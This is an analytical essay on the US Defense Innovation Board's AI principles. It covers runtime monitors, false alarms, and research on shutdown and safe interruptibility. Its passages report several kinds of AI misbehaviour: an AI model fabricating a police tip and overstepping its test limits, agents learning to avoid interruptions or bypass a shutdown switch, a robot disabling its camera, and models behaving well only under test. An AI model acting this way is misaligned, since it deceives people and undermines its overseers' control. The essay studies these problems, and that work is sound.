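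Defining intended behavior is probably the hardest part. The Defense Innovation Board wanted designers and users to draw up an "ontology" of failures, a catalogue of the ways a system could fail and how much harm each could do. It suggested including enemy manipulation, influences that nobody had modeled, and failures in how people and machines work together. For the drone, these might be a false satellite navigation signal, strong wind in a mountain pass, and an operator who wrongly believes the weapon is locked. The catalogue helps engineers choose limits, but it covers only failures that someone has thought of.

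### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that watches a system while it operates and overrides it when it reaches a set limit. It usually has a checker that measures something, a backup controller, and a rule for when the backup takes over. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

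The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room. If the drone flies at 50 meters per second and banks at 30 degrees, its turning radius is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 30°) ≈ 440 meters

A drone heading straight for the edge would therefore get another 440 meters closer before flying parallel to it. Engineers might add 100 meters for a two-second delay in switching and 20 meters for errors in the measured position. The backup would then have to take over at least 560 meters from the edge. With a tailwind of 15 meters per second, that distance grows to about 820 meters. Using the larger margin on every side would leave the AI about 8.4 kilometers of the box's 10-kilometer width.

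In return, the Army gets a guarantee that the drone will not leave the box, whatever the image software does, as long as the position error stays below 20 meters, the wind stays below 15 meters per second, and the checker and backup work. Testers can concentrate on a small program with few inputs, and they may be able to verify it by mathematical proof. But an enemy can break the guarantee by feeding the drone a false position.

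The Air Force has used a similar device on F-16 fighters since 2014, though it overrides a human pilot instead of an AI. Its computer predicts the plane's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment because repeated interruptions of low flights would have been dangerous and annoying.

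The hardware blocks Milo Medin had in mind are even simpler. Breaking Defense gave the example of the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept a machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in front of it. The gear worked because its designers knew exactly which event to prevent and could tie the gun to the position of the blade. It could not stop a pilot from shooting at a friendly plane, because it had no way to detect whose plane it was.

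A monitor on the drone has the same limitation. It can keep the weapon locked until the operator approves a target, but it cannot tell whether the operator approved the wrong truck. The drone could also stay inside its box but circle in a way that makes a neighboring country's air defenses think it is preparing to attack. "Do not cause a crisis" is a reasonable instruction, but no sensor can measure whether the drone is following it. The problem is worse with the systems Danny Hillis worried about, which find ways around rules, because they might learn to do harm while staying just within every limit.

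A monitor can catch more if engineers train it to recognize suspicious behavior, but it will then make mistakes of its own. Anthropic described one such monitor in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It watches for AI models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A single mechanism therefore detects the problem, decides what to do and shuts the task down, but nobody can calculate a safe margin for it as they can for the edge of a box.

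### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The drone's software may fail because the scene is unlike anything in its training pictures. The board wanted AI systems to "know when they do not know something", and researchers have tried several ways of building this in:

- **Confidence.** The software gives each label a score, and a low score raises an alarm. This is cheap, but image software can be very confident and wrong, as it was when it took the altered panda for a gibbon.
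- **Distance.** Inside the program, each picture becomes a long list of numbers. Engineers can measure how far a new picture's list lies from those of the training pictures and flag the most distant ones.
- **Disagreement.** Engineers train several programs separately and raise an alarm when they give different labels. If all of them learned from the same desert pictures, though, they may agree on the same mistake over snow.

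All three methods measure how unusual an input looks to the software, which is only loosely related to whether the software labels it correctly. A truck painted purple could trigger an alarm even if the software labels it correctly. The software could also mistake a farm tractor pulling a long pipe for an armored vehicle without triggering an alarm, because the tractor looks so much like the armored vehicles in the training pictures.

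Tests can also make these detectors look better than they are. A detector can fairly easily separate pictures of vehicles from pictures of handwritten numbers. Separating familiar trucks from a slightly different model is much harder, and closer to what the drone would face. Testers therefore have to guess what surprises the drone is likely to meet on a particular mission, and use unfamiliar pictures that resemble them.

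### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose something goes wrong on 1 mission in 1,000. A detector catches 95% of the faulty missions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones. In 10,000 missions the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty missions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sound missions | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All missions | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

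If every alarm shuts the drone down, only 9 or 10 of about 210 shutdowns will be justified, or about 1 in 22, even though the detector seems accurate. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Even 2% is demanding for a detector that checks continuously. A computer that checks once a second makes 21,600 checks in six hours. If the errors are independent, it can raise a false alarm on only about one check in a million to stay within 2%. Errors in successive pictures are usually related, which makes the requirement less strict. Engineers can also require a warning to last for, say, ten seconds before it counts, but this delays the response by ten seconds.

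The detector's accuracy is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of faults, testers would have to see it catch 59 in a row. At one fault per 1,000 missions, that many would take about 59,000 missions to occur naturally. In practice, testers would plant faults, and the result might not hold for other kinds of fault.

A second check helps if it is independent of the first. With the same accuracy, it would cut the 200 false alarms to about 4 and still confirm 9 of the 10 faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar check on records of the company's AI models' work. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, almost 2%, with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

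The first scan looked for internet access, not misbehavior, so the 9.2 million were not all false alarms in the strict sense. Still, the search shows how much material a broad first check can produce for each serious case. Anthropic could also take its time because it was reviewing past events, whereas a drone operator may have only seconds for a second check.

Whether 200 needless shutdowns are too many depends on how much harm they do. With these figures, automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average only if stopping a faulty mission prevents more than 21 times the harm that a needless shutdown causes. A surveillance drone that circles for five minutes loses little, but if it was watching for ambushes ahead of a convoy, soldiers could die. An air-defense battery that shuts down as a missile approaches could lose the base it is protecting. An enemy that learns which pattern or signal makes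 the drones turn back can also trigger false alarms whenever it wants them gone.

This is a good reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak warning could lock the weapon but leave the camera running, and only a strong one would end the mission.

### Safe states and lost radio links

Turning off a desk computer usually leaves it harmless, but turning off a drone in flight makes it fall. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each system and situation, and every choice for the drone has drawbacks:

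| Response | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapon | The software may have identified a target wrongly | The troops below may lose protection they need |
| Circle a preset point | The operator needs time to understand the problem | Fuel runs down, and the enemy can predict the path |
| Fly home | The camera or image software has failed | The route may cross friendly air defenses |
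| Land at once | An engine is failing over open ground | The enemy may capture the drone |
| Cut the engine | The drone is heading for a crowd and nothing else works | The wreck may kill someone else |

The Defense Innovation Board's advice to halt or ask a person for guidance allows for this variety. For complicated systems, the board also recommended isolation, so that one part can fail without causing the rest to fail, and graceful failure, in which the system loses abilities gradually. Locking the drone's weapon while the drone keeps flying is a simple example of both.

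A drone's request for guidance is useless if the radio link is down. Terrain can block the signal and the enemy can jam it, so engineers have to decide in advance what the drone should do when it loses contact. If it carries on as before, nobody can stop it, but if it flies home, the enemy can force drones to leave by jamming their signals.

One compromise is to have the weapon require a new, digitally signed permission every 30 seconds. If the permissions stop, the weapon locks, but the drone keeps filming and tries to restore the link. The signature keeps the enemy from forging permission. Jamming would still disarm the drone. Commanders might accept that over a supply road, but probably not when the drone is defending a ship.

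### The limits of human attention

Even with a perfect link, a person may be too slow. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a warning and another 20 to understand it, the drone will have flown 1.5 kilometers by then, more than the 820 meters available at the edge of the box. The monitor therefore has to handle the boundary by itself, while the operator can deal with questions that allow more time, such as whether the truck is the right one.

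False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. An operator who supervised 200 missions a year at the rates above would get about four alarms a year, but a real one only about every five years. Many operators would come to treat an alarm as a fault in the detector. If they dismissed half of the real alarms, the detector and operator together would catch about 48% of faults instead of 95%. The Patriot crews had the opposite habit of trusting their computer too readily, but both habits come from long experience with a machine that almost always behaves the same way.

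Regular drills with planted faults would help, because operators would see faults more often than once in five years. Designers can also show what triggered an alarm, for example by displaying the truck beside the closest training pictures. Neither measure helps much when an operator has to watch 20 drones at once.

### How slowly people can notice

Many AI systems run without anyone watching, and people learn what happened by reading the records later. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a page with a police tip form, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, which contained no description.

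For the test, Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company acknowledged that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A monitor that enforced these rules literally would probably have let the tip through.

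Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test records. The review had started with its cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk ones for last. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company stopped the test the same day. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which it said was as soon as its technical review was complete. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

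Nobody acted on the tip, because the police email system had marked it as spam. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the result, but the spam filter was a large part of the reason. Stopping the test in September did not affect the message, which had been in the police department's records since July.

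A check before submission would have been far more useful than a quick shutdown afterward, but the checker would have to identify which click was final. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the last step, and several times Claude submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic chose a blunter safe state, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

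### When a machine learns from being stopped

Frequent interruptions can change what a learning system does. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that recent work had shown how such systems could "learn to behave optimally despite interruptions from operators". It cited *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong of Oxford. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that bring higher rewards.

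Orseau and Armstrong start with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside, which matters more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The outdoor reward now averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended to teach it that.

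One proposed way to make a robot interruptible is to build the interruption into its own choice of actions. When someone presses a stop button, the robot's program temporarily follows different instructions, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen them itself. The program is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still comes to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the program learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After every step, they move the old estimate part of the way toward a new target:

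- **Q-learning:** reward + *γ* × the value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + *γ* × the value of the next action *actually taken*

The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a learning drone can stay west for a value of 7 or fly east, where taking photographs is worth 10. The flight east itself earns nothing, and *γ* is 0.9. Half the time, an operator interrupts the drone in the east and makes it turn back, which is worth 2.

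Q-learning leaves out the forced turn when it values the flight east, because photographing is still the best action available there. Its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the drone keeps going east. Sarsa uses 10 on half the flights and 2 on the others, so its average target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. That is less than the 7 for staying west, so the drone learns to stay there, away from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong state that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

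Q-learning avoids the problem only if engineers put the interruption in the right place. If the operator cut the power while the drone was taking photographs, and the program recorded a reward of zero for photographing, Q-learning would also learn not to go east.

The proof also depends on conditions that are hard to meet outside a laboratory. It assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a program that tries every action in every situation infinitely often, but a drone that crashes cannot go back and try something else. To keep exploring, the program must also sometimes ignore the button while it learns. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the program would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Engineers could train a program that way in a simulator, but no commander would accept it on an armed drone. The board was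 therefore too optimistic when it called this line of work "of particular interest" for use in the open world.

Interruptions are harder to handle in teams of machines. When an operator interrupts one drone, a second drone that learns only from its own rewards may change its behavior in response. Later work showed that the conditions for a single machine do not automatically apply to such teams, though it helps if the machines can recognize interruptions and not learn from those experiences.

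### Would a planning system accept shutdown?

Safe interruptibility means that interruptions do not distort what a program learns, but it does not guarantee that a system able to plan ahead will let people turn it off. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample in which a program can receive a reward of 1 per step on a route where it is often interrupted, or 0.9 per step on a route where it never is. If the program includes the interruptions when it calculates the best plan, it chooses the second route because the total reward is higher, without any fear of the button or wish to survive.

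They also report that even an idealized agent, one too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. They offer this, correctly, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system would necessarily resist shutdown. But designers would have to build the agent to plan as if no interruption were coming, and the result assumes that people have already given it the right rewards. A system that ignores the stop button also has no reason to protect it, so it might fly through the antenna that carries the stop signal if that were the shortest way to its target.

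The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), presented the paper's result as a new approach to "corrigibility", the wider problem of building machines that cooperate with correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley instead asked when a machine would have its own reason to leave the switch to a person. They found that uncertainty about what the person wants can give it one.

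Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its operator and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for an operator who always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so waiting is best.

That reason to wait for the operator weakens as the machine grows more confident and the operator less reliable. If the machine is 95% sure its plan is good, acting is worth 8.5. Waiting for an operator who makes the wrong call a fifth of the time is worth only 7.4, so by its own estimate the machine would do better to bypass the switch. This is a concern for military use, where operators are often tired and hurried. The machine's confidence may also be mistaken.

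The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about its preferences, a capable agent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Theorists have proposed ways to avoid those assumptions, but nobody has shown that these methods work reliably in large trained systems. For the drone, a physical cutoff in the weapon's firing circuit that the drone's software cannot change is safer. The cutoff protects against a bad shot, but it would do little against a planning system that could persuade its operator to leave the weapon on.

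## Did the military's testing culture produce the accident framing?

The military's testing culture probably only partly produced the accident framing. The Department of Defense had long dealt with weapons that behaved in unintended ways, so its officials could easily see AI danger the same way. But AI researchers and technology companies that did not test weapons had already described the danger in much the same words, and the main drafter of the principles had worked among them. The military's testing culture better explains why the department was so confident that it could handle the danger.

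### How to test the explanation

The accident framing is the view that the main danger from AI is a system failing to do what its designers and users intended, and that better engineering and testing can prevent this. The department may have taken this view because it already had offices, standards and words for that kind of failure.

This kind of explanation has a good precedent. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asked why American nuclear planners had calculated blast damage for decades but left out fire, which could destroy a larger area. She traced the omission to the Second World War, when the air force built its expertise around hitting particular targets with high explosive. Planners therefore had data and methods for blast, and they tended to dismiss fire as too unpredictable to calculate.

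Eden had archives and interviews with the people who did the calculations. There is much less evidence about the AI principles. The Defense Innovation Board listed a transcript as an attachment to the minutes of its October 2019 meeting, but the page for it is blank. The best remaining sources are the board's long supporting document and the recollections of Heather Roff, the outside expert who did most of the writing.

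The military's testing culture is a more likely source of the accident framing if military testers supplied the wording, or if the text moved toward their vocabulary once defense officials could edit it. It is a less likely source if people with no connection to weapons testing used the same framing earlier, especially if the drafters had read their work. Similarities between the AI principles and older military rules are weak evidence by themselves, since civilian and military engineers share much of their training.

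### The board's faith in military engineering

The Defense Innovation Board credited the department with "a culture of safety and precision" and told it to hold AI to the standard it had achieved with other complex systems. The board treated the department's commitment to testing as a sign of ethical seriousness, even if the military did not call it ethics. It noted under the heading "What is not different about AI" that unintended consequences were nothing new to systems engineers, and it wrote that AI "ought not be any different" from other equipment when it came to testing.

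Two members were just as confident when they spoke to reporters. Michael McQuade praised the department's long experience of "doing complex, dangerous things", according to Breaking Defense. Milo Medin said the military cared a great deal about making its systems work as intended, and that AI would not change this.

The board's main example was the Navy's nuclear reactors. It reported that American nuclear-powered warships had traveled more than 162 million miles and accumulated over 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. It added that it was not suggesting the use of AI in the nuclear enterprise.

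Running for 6,900 reactor-years without an accident is an impressive record, but it shows with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than about once in 2,300 reactor-years. A fleet of roughly 100 reactors could still have one every 23 years. Engineers have better grounds for confidence than this record alone, because they understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands a large trained model.

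The Navy's reactor program is also unusual because one office oversees the reactors from design to disposal and trains their operators, under a director who serves an eight-year term. The 2018 AI strategy took nearly the opposite approach, encouraging quick experiments by troops far from any central office. The Patriot missile system, also a Defense Department program, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and is probably a closer comparison for automated weapons than the reactors.

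Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with the loss of 228 lives, contrary to Breaking Defense's remark that nobody had put the nuclear warships to the ultimate test of sinking. The Navy has found no serious release of radioactivity from either reactor, which supports the board's claim. But the most widely accepted explanation for the loss of the *Thresher* is that an electrical failure made its reactor shut down, so the crew lost the power they needed to drive back to the surface. The reactor may therefore have been safe in the engineers' sense and still have contributed, by shutting down, to the deaths of everyone on board.

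The length of the testing material also seems to support the explanation. An appendix on how the department buys and tests equipment fills 14 of the supporting document's 74 pages, more than twice as many as the appendix on the law of war. But Roff gave a different reason for this emphasis in Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning, avec Heather M. Roff* (2024). Asked how anyone could test such systems against a changing battlefield with data that might be wrong, Roff answered that the document dwelt on testing "exactly for these reasons". This suggests that the appendix's length reflects doubt that the military already knew how to test AI.

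McQuade did not put testing first either. According to GovCIO Media, he picked out four of the board's twelve recommendations as the most important: a formal response from the department, the growth of AI engineering, a method for managing risk, and a yearly conference on AI safety, security and robustness. All but the first suit an engineer's view of the problem, but he left out the recommendation to strengthen military testing.

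### Two uses of "unintended"

The word "unintended" is the closest verbal link between the principles and older weapons policy. The department wrote its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons to reduce failures that could cause "unintended engagements". In 2019, the board wanted people or machines to be able to stop systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The board also cited the directive repeatedly and used the phrase "unintended engagements" when it warned that hurried development could lead to accidents and international instability.

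The board almost certainly had the older phrase in mind, but it would have needed a word like "unintended" anyway. The Defense Department cannot promise, as a hospital can, that its software will avoid harming people, because, as the board noted, it "already intends to inflict harm on adversaries, when legal and ethical". Any safety rule that covers weapons therefore has to distinguish unintended harm from the harm commanders want.

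The same problem affected the principle on bias, which has little to do with weapons testing. The board wanted targeting software to be biased toward enemy combatants, so it wrote "unintended bias" rather than condemning all bias. The word "unintended" may therefore come more from the military's purpose than from its test offices.

### What the drafters took from AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. The robot might also switch off its camera if engineers reward it for seeing no mess.

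This is the accident framing almost word for word, written three years before the board's vote and without the Pentagon's help. It also covers more than "accident" in the narrow sense, since the robot with the disabled camera is competently pursuing a badly chosen goal. The board cited the paper in its footnote on distributional shift. Amodei also took part in the board's consultations, though nothing in the published record shows that he influenced the wording.

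Several other works from the same field appear in the board's discussion of governability:

- Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, in a 2015 article on concerns about AI, compared one risk to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might obey too literally and endanger pedestrians. The board cited the article when it warned that the real world offers many ways for a system to fail.
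- Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, gave a talk on AI safety in 2016. The board referred readers to it for the causes of failure that designers should catalogue.
- José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whom the board described as Cambridge scholars, listed features of AI systems that matter for safety. These included how the system and its environment affect each other and how well people can supervise it.
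- Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety in 2018 into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the goal that people really want it to have. Robustness means keeping it safe when something unexpected happens, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs.

DeepMind's last two categories, robustness and assurance, closely resemble the board's principles. The reliable principle calls for robustness, and the governable principle calls for a way to detect trouble and stop the system, which is roughly what Ortega and colleagues meant by assurance. The board had no separate principle for specification. It mentioned "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" only in its discussion of reliability, as a kind of poor performance that testers should look for.

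The drafters knew that a system could have the wrong goal, yet they filed the problem under performance measurement, which is some of the best evidence for the influence of testing. They might have done so because the department had testers but no office for choosing machines' goals. But the board also wanted an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", which covers part of specification, and few people in 2019 had a practical method for checking a system's goals.

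Roff's career suggests how this research reached the board. She had been a research scientist at DeepMind and was an associate fellow at a Cambridge AI research center, according to her Government Executive biography. She had also taught at the Air Force Academy, so she knew both AI research and the military. No source connects the citations to her time at DeepMind, but that is a more direct route than any known one from the Pentagon's test offices. The board named many members of its internal working group. The operational test office was not among them, although it may have been one of the unnamed "other Components".

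Some of AI researchers' vocabulary had reached the Pentagon even before the board started drafting. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at a Pentagon unit that brings in commercial technology, used it in a presentation on the newly created Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He said the department would ask the board for help with principles and would focus on "long-term and short-term AI safety", ExecutiveGov reported.

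### Civilian principles with the same message

A fair way to test this explanation is to check whether organizations without weapons testers framed AI danger differently. Roff and her colleagues surveyed the existing sets of AI principles before writing their own, and at least two of those sets closely resemble the board's.

Google published its principles in June 2018, just after it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven. It promised to build and test AI for safety, to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm", and to monitor some systems after release. Google had become the best-known symbol of resistance to military AI, yet it described the danger and the remedy much as the board would a year later.

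The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 with American support. It called for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The board wanted "safety, security, and robustness" tested across a system's "entire life cycle". The board said in a footnote that it chose the word "traceable" to match the OECD's principles, so it probably borrowed the safety and life-cycle wording too, or at least welcomed the match.

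In a 2016 study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board, which advises the military, had also asked for testing throughout a system's life. MITRE quoted the study in its part of the testing appendix. The life-cycle idea could therefore have come from either side. Still, if a technology company and an economic organization could arrive at the accident framing without test ranges, the Pentagon could have too.

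### Law, recruitment and fear of escalation

Lawyers can also reach this view from the law of war, without knowing anything about software tests. The law of war imposes duties on people, not weapons. The department's legal manual, which the board quoted at length, states that "an inanimate object could not assume an 'obligation'". The board likewise called AI systems tools without legal or moral agency and warned against treating them as human. A tool in this sense can malfunction but cannot commit a crime or mutiny, so anything it does against its user's wishes is unintended behavior.

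Lawyers may also have contributed to the off switch. The manual's examples of precautions include building a weapon "to deactivate automatically after a certain period of time". A 1996 international protocol already required something similar of antipersonnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery, no more than one in 1,000 of which may still work after 120 days. The law can't explain the whole framing, though, because most of the AI the board had in mind would never take part in an attack.

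Legal thinking and testing are also hard to separate. Department lawyers drew on work connected with the 2012 directive when they wrote the manual. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a disarmament group, had earlier argued that "meaningful human control" over weapons begins before a war, with testing and evaluation, continues during the fighting, and includes holding people to account afterward. The board adopted similar layers of control and cited their paper, so one of the military's critics had helped to supply a case for testing.

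Roff told the Carnegie Council that the department's official standard of "appropriate" human judgment was "much more tactical" than meaningful human control. In her account, officials asked whether engineers had done their work correctly beforehand and whether someone had then used the weapon correctly. This account, from a participant, directly supports the view that the department thought like an engineering organization, although she also said that the two standards overlapped a great deal.

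The department's need for engineers explains why it wanted principles in 2018 better than it explains their content. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that the board was partly trying to reassure the public that military leaders took concerns about bias and accountability seriously. The accident framing may have helped with recruitment, since it turned a moral argument about war into technical problems that engineers like to solve. But the Google employees who signed the petition mainly objected to helping the military at all. More reliable software would not have resolved that objection, and might have made the weapons they opposed more useful.

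Strategists added the fear that machines could escalate a crisis faster than leaders could calm it. The board cited studies of AI and nuclear risk by RAND and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and *Technology Roulette* (2018) by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who took part in the consultations. Danzig argued that the pursuit of military superiority could lead to a loss of control through accidents and unexpected interactions between systems.

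In August 2019 two scholars associated with the Air Force proposed an AI-based system for American nuclear command. It resembled Russia's "dead hand", which could launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Robert Work and Jack Shanahan both said publicly that they personally opposed such systems. Strategists are therefore the most likely source of the word "escalatory" in the board's governable principle. They worried about rivalry more than testers did, but they also wrote about accidents and unintended outcomes. Their influence could therefore have strengthened the accident framing as well as widened it.

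### Where the words probably came from

The table separates what the documents establish from what similar wording only suggests. "Domain of use" has the least certain origin. Automotive engineers were already using "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds and weather a self-driving car can handle. The board discussed self-driving cars but did not cite that term.

| Term | Likeliest source | Documented | Inferred |
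|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Self-driving car engineering | The board used self-driving cars as an example | That it adapted the car engineers' term |
| Distributional shift | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | The board cited the paper for it | Nothing important |
| Safety, security and robustness | The OECD's principles | The board matched "traceable" to the OECD | That it borrowed this phrase too |
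| Unintended behavior | AI safety research and the 2012 directive | The board cited both | How much each contributed |
| Deactivation | The law of war manual | The board quoted the manual's passage on automatic deactivation | That the passage shaped the principle |

Only one of the five terms can be firmly traced to a source, and that source is AI researchers. "Deactivation" probably came from military sources, and "unintended behavior" may have come from military sources or elsewhere. None of the five terms clearly comes from a test office.

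### Doubts about testing, inside and outside the board

The board openly doubted that the department's tests would work for some learning systems, which suggests that the testing culture did not simply determine its view. Its main drafter, Roff, was even more skeptical. In the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), she said that merely understanding what the risk of failure looks like was "incredibly difficult". She also thought the department paid too little attention to how people and machines work together, and lacked good data on how people think when they use these systems.

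Testing depends on a written requirement. Engineers can require a radio to work within a certain range of frequencies, but for an autonomous system they have to describe a range of acceptable behaviors. Roff said in 2024 that nobody had worked out how to do this.

These doubts suggest that the drafters knew testing had limits, but the military's testing culture could still have led them to define the problem as something to measure. When the board found that tests fell short, it mostly recommended better tests, more research and new benchmarks. It also advised the department to study arms competition and strategic stability, but did not make that advice a principle. AI researchers also tended to define problems as things to measure, however, so the board's recommendations are not evidence of whether it learned the habit from them or from the military.

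Danny Hillis's argument for an off switch is harder to explain by the military's testing culture. He drew on his experience building AI, as Federal News Network reported, rather than on a weapon that had failed a test. The self-preserving behavior he feared is also closer to misalignment than to malfunction. But he too described the problem as unpredictable behavior, which his colleagues could address with ordinary engineering. By using the broad word "unintended", the board could include his fear without deciding whether it differed in kind from a coding error.

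The best evidence that military habits shaped the final text is the department's edits in February 2020, made after the outside experts had finished. The department replaced "robustness", an AI researchers' term, with "effectiveness", a testers' term, and removed "escalatory", a strategists' term. Both edits moved the principles toward the language of weapons testing. But a tester would have had good reason to resist shortening "domain of use" to "uses", so testers may have influenced the edits but probably did not control them.

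## What does a focus on unintended behavior leave out?

A focus on unintended behavior leaves out the harm people do on purpose with AI that works correctly, and most of the danger that builds up between rival armed forces. It also encourages too much trust in testing. Tests can miss accidents caused by unusual combinations of small faults, and they may mislead people about an AI system that behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested.

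Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* said the Defense Innovation Board's main concern was that an AI weapon might not perform as intended. That is a fair reading of the reliable and governable principles, but the board's supporting document covers more than the principles do.

### Weapons that work

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley, and it finds and kills six armed men. The drone has stayed within its domain of use and done what the commander wanted, so neither the reliability principle nor the governability principle gives anyone a reason to stop it. Opponents of autonomous weapons would still object, because no person decided to kill those six men.

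The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), then a coalition of more than 60 organizations, raised concerns about the ethics, legality and spread of fully autonomous weapons and their effect on human rights, as well as their technical problems. Human Rights Watch (2018) based its moral case on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. It argued that countries should not develop weapons that conflict with either.

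The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, objects partly on practical grounds. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a general target description, and sensor readings then trigger the strike. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit.

A shepherd who carries a rifle to guard against wolves would fit the drone's target description. The commander did not mean to kill shepherds, so the shepherd's death would probably count as an unintended engagement. But the software would have worked as designed, and a test that scored it on finding people with rifles would count this as a success.

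Better target descriptions and tests might keep an autonomous weapon from killing a civilian by mistake, but they would not satisfy the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC also objected to the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. It thought these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. It has since recommended banning all such weapons, however reliable, as well as unpredictable autonomous weapons.

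The Department of Defense replies that the law of war already governs intended force. People may not use inherently indiscriminate weapons or carry out attacks they expect to do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the United States argued that using a technology that protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than refusing it. For instance, a drone that can wait for a clear view might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier.

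The "responsible" principle is the other part of the reply. Defense Innovation Board member Michael McQuade told Breaking Defense, "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well.'" The board described three layers of responsibility. The first covers the people who design, buy and test a system, and the second covers commanders and operators during the fighting. The third applies afterward, when the military can punish violations and the United States answers for wrongful acts under international law.

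This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the department had no rules for intended force, but it does not address the view that the existing rules are inadequate. The board noted that some members of the public wanted a ban, and it referred readers to its appendix on the law of war. The appendix explains current law but does not discuss whether to change it.

Brookings saw "much common ground" between the department and its critics, since both wanted to prevent out-of-control weapons. That shared aim covers only part of the dispute, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also opposed autonomous weapons that did exactly what their users wanted. It also objected to principles as a substitute for a treaty. Two weeks before the board's vote, the campaign (2019) told the UN General Assembly that additional "guiding principles" were "a form of diplomatic treading water", referring to the UN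 negotiations rather than the board.

Intended harm can also come from systems other than weapons. The board warned that AI could make it easier to combine large amounts of data about Americans, which might tempt intelligence agencies to collect more. Such a system could pass every test and be easy to shut off, yet still invade people's privacy. The board again relied on existing rules, in this case the department's commitment to collect only what it reasonably needs.

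### Accidents that nobody foresees

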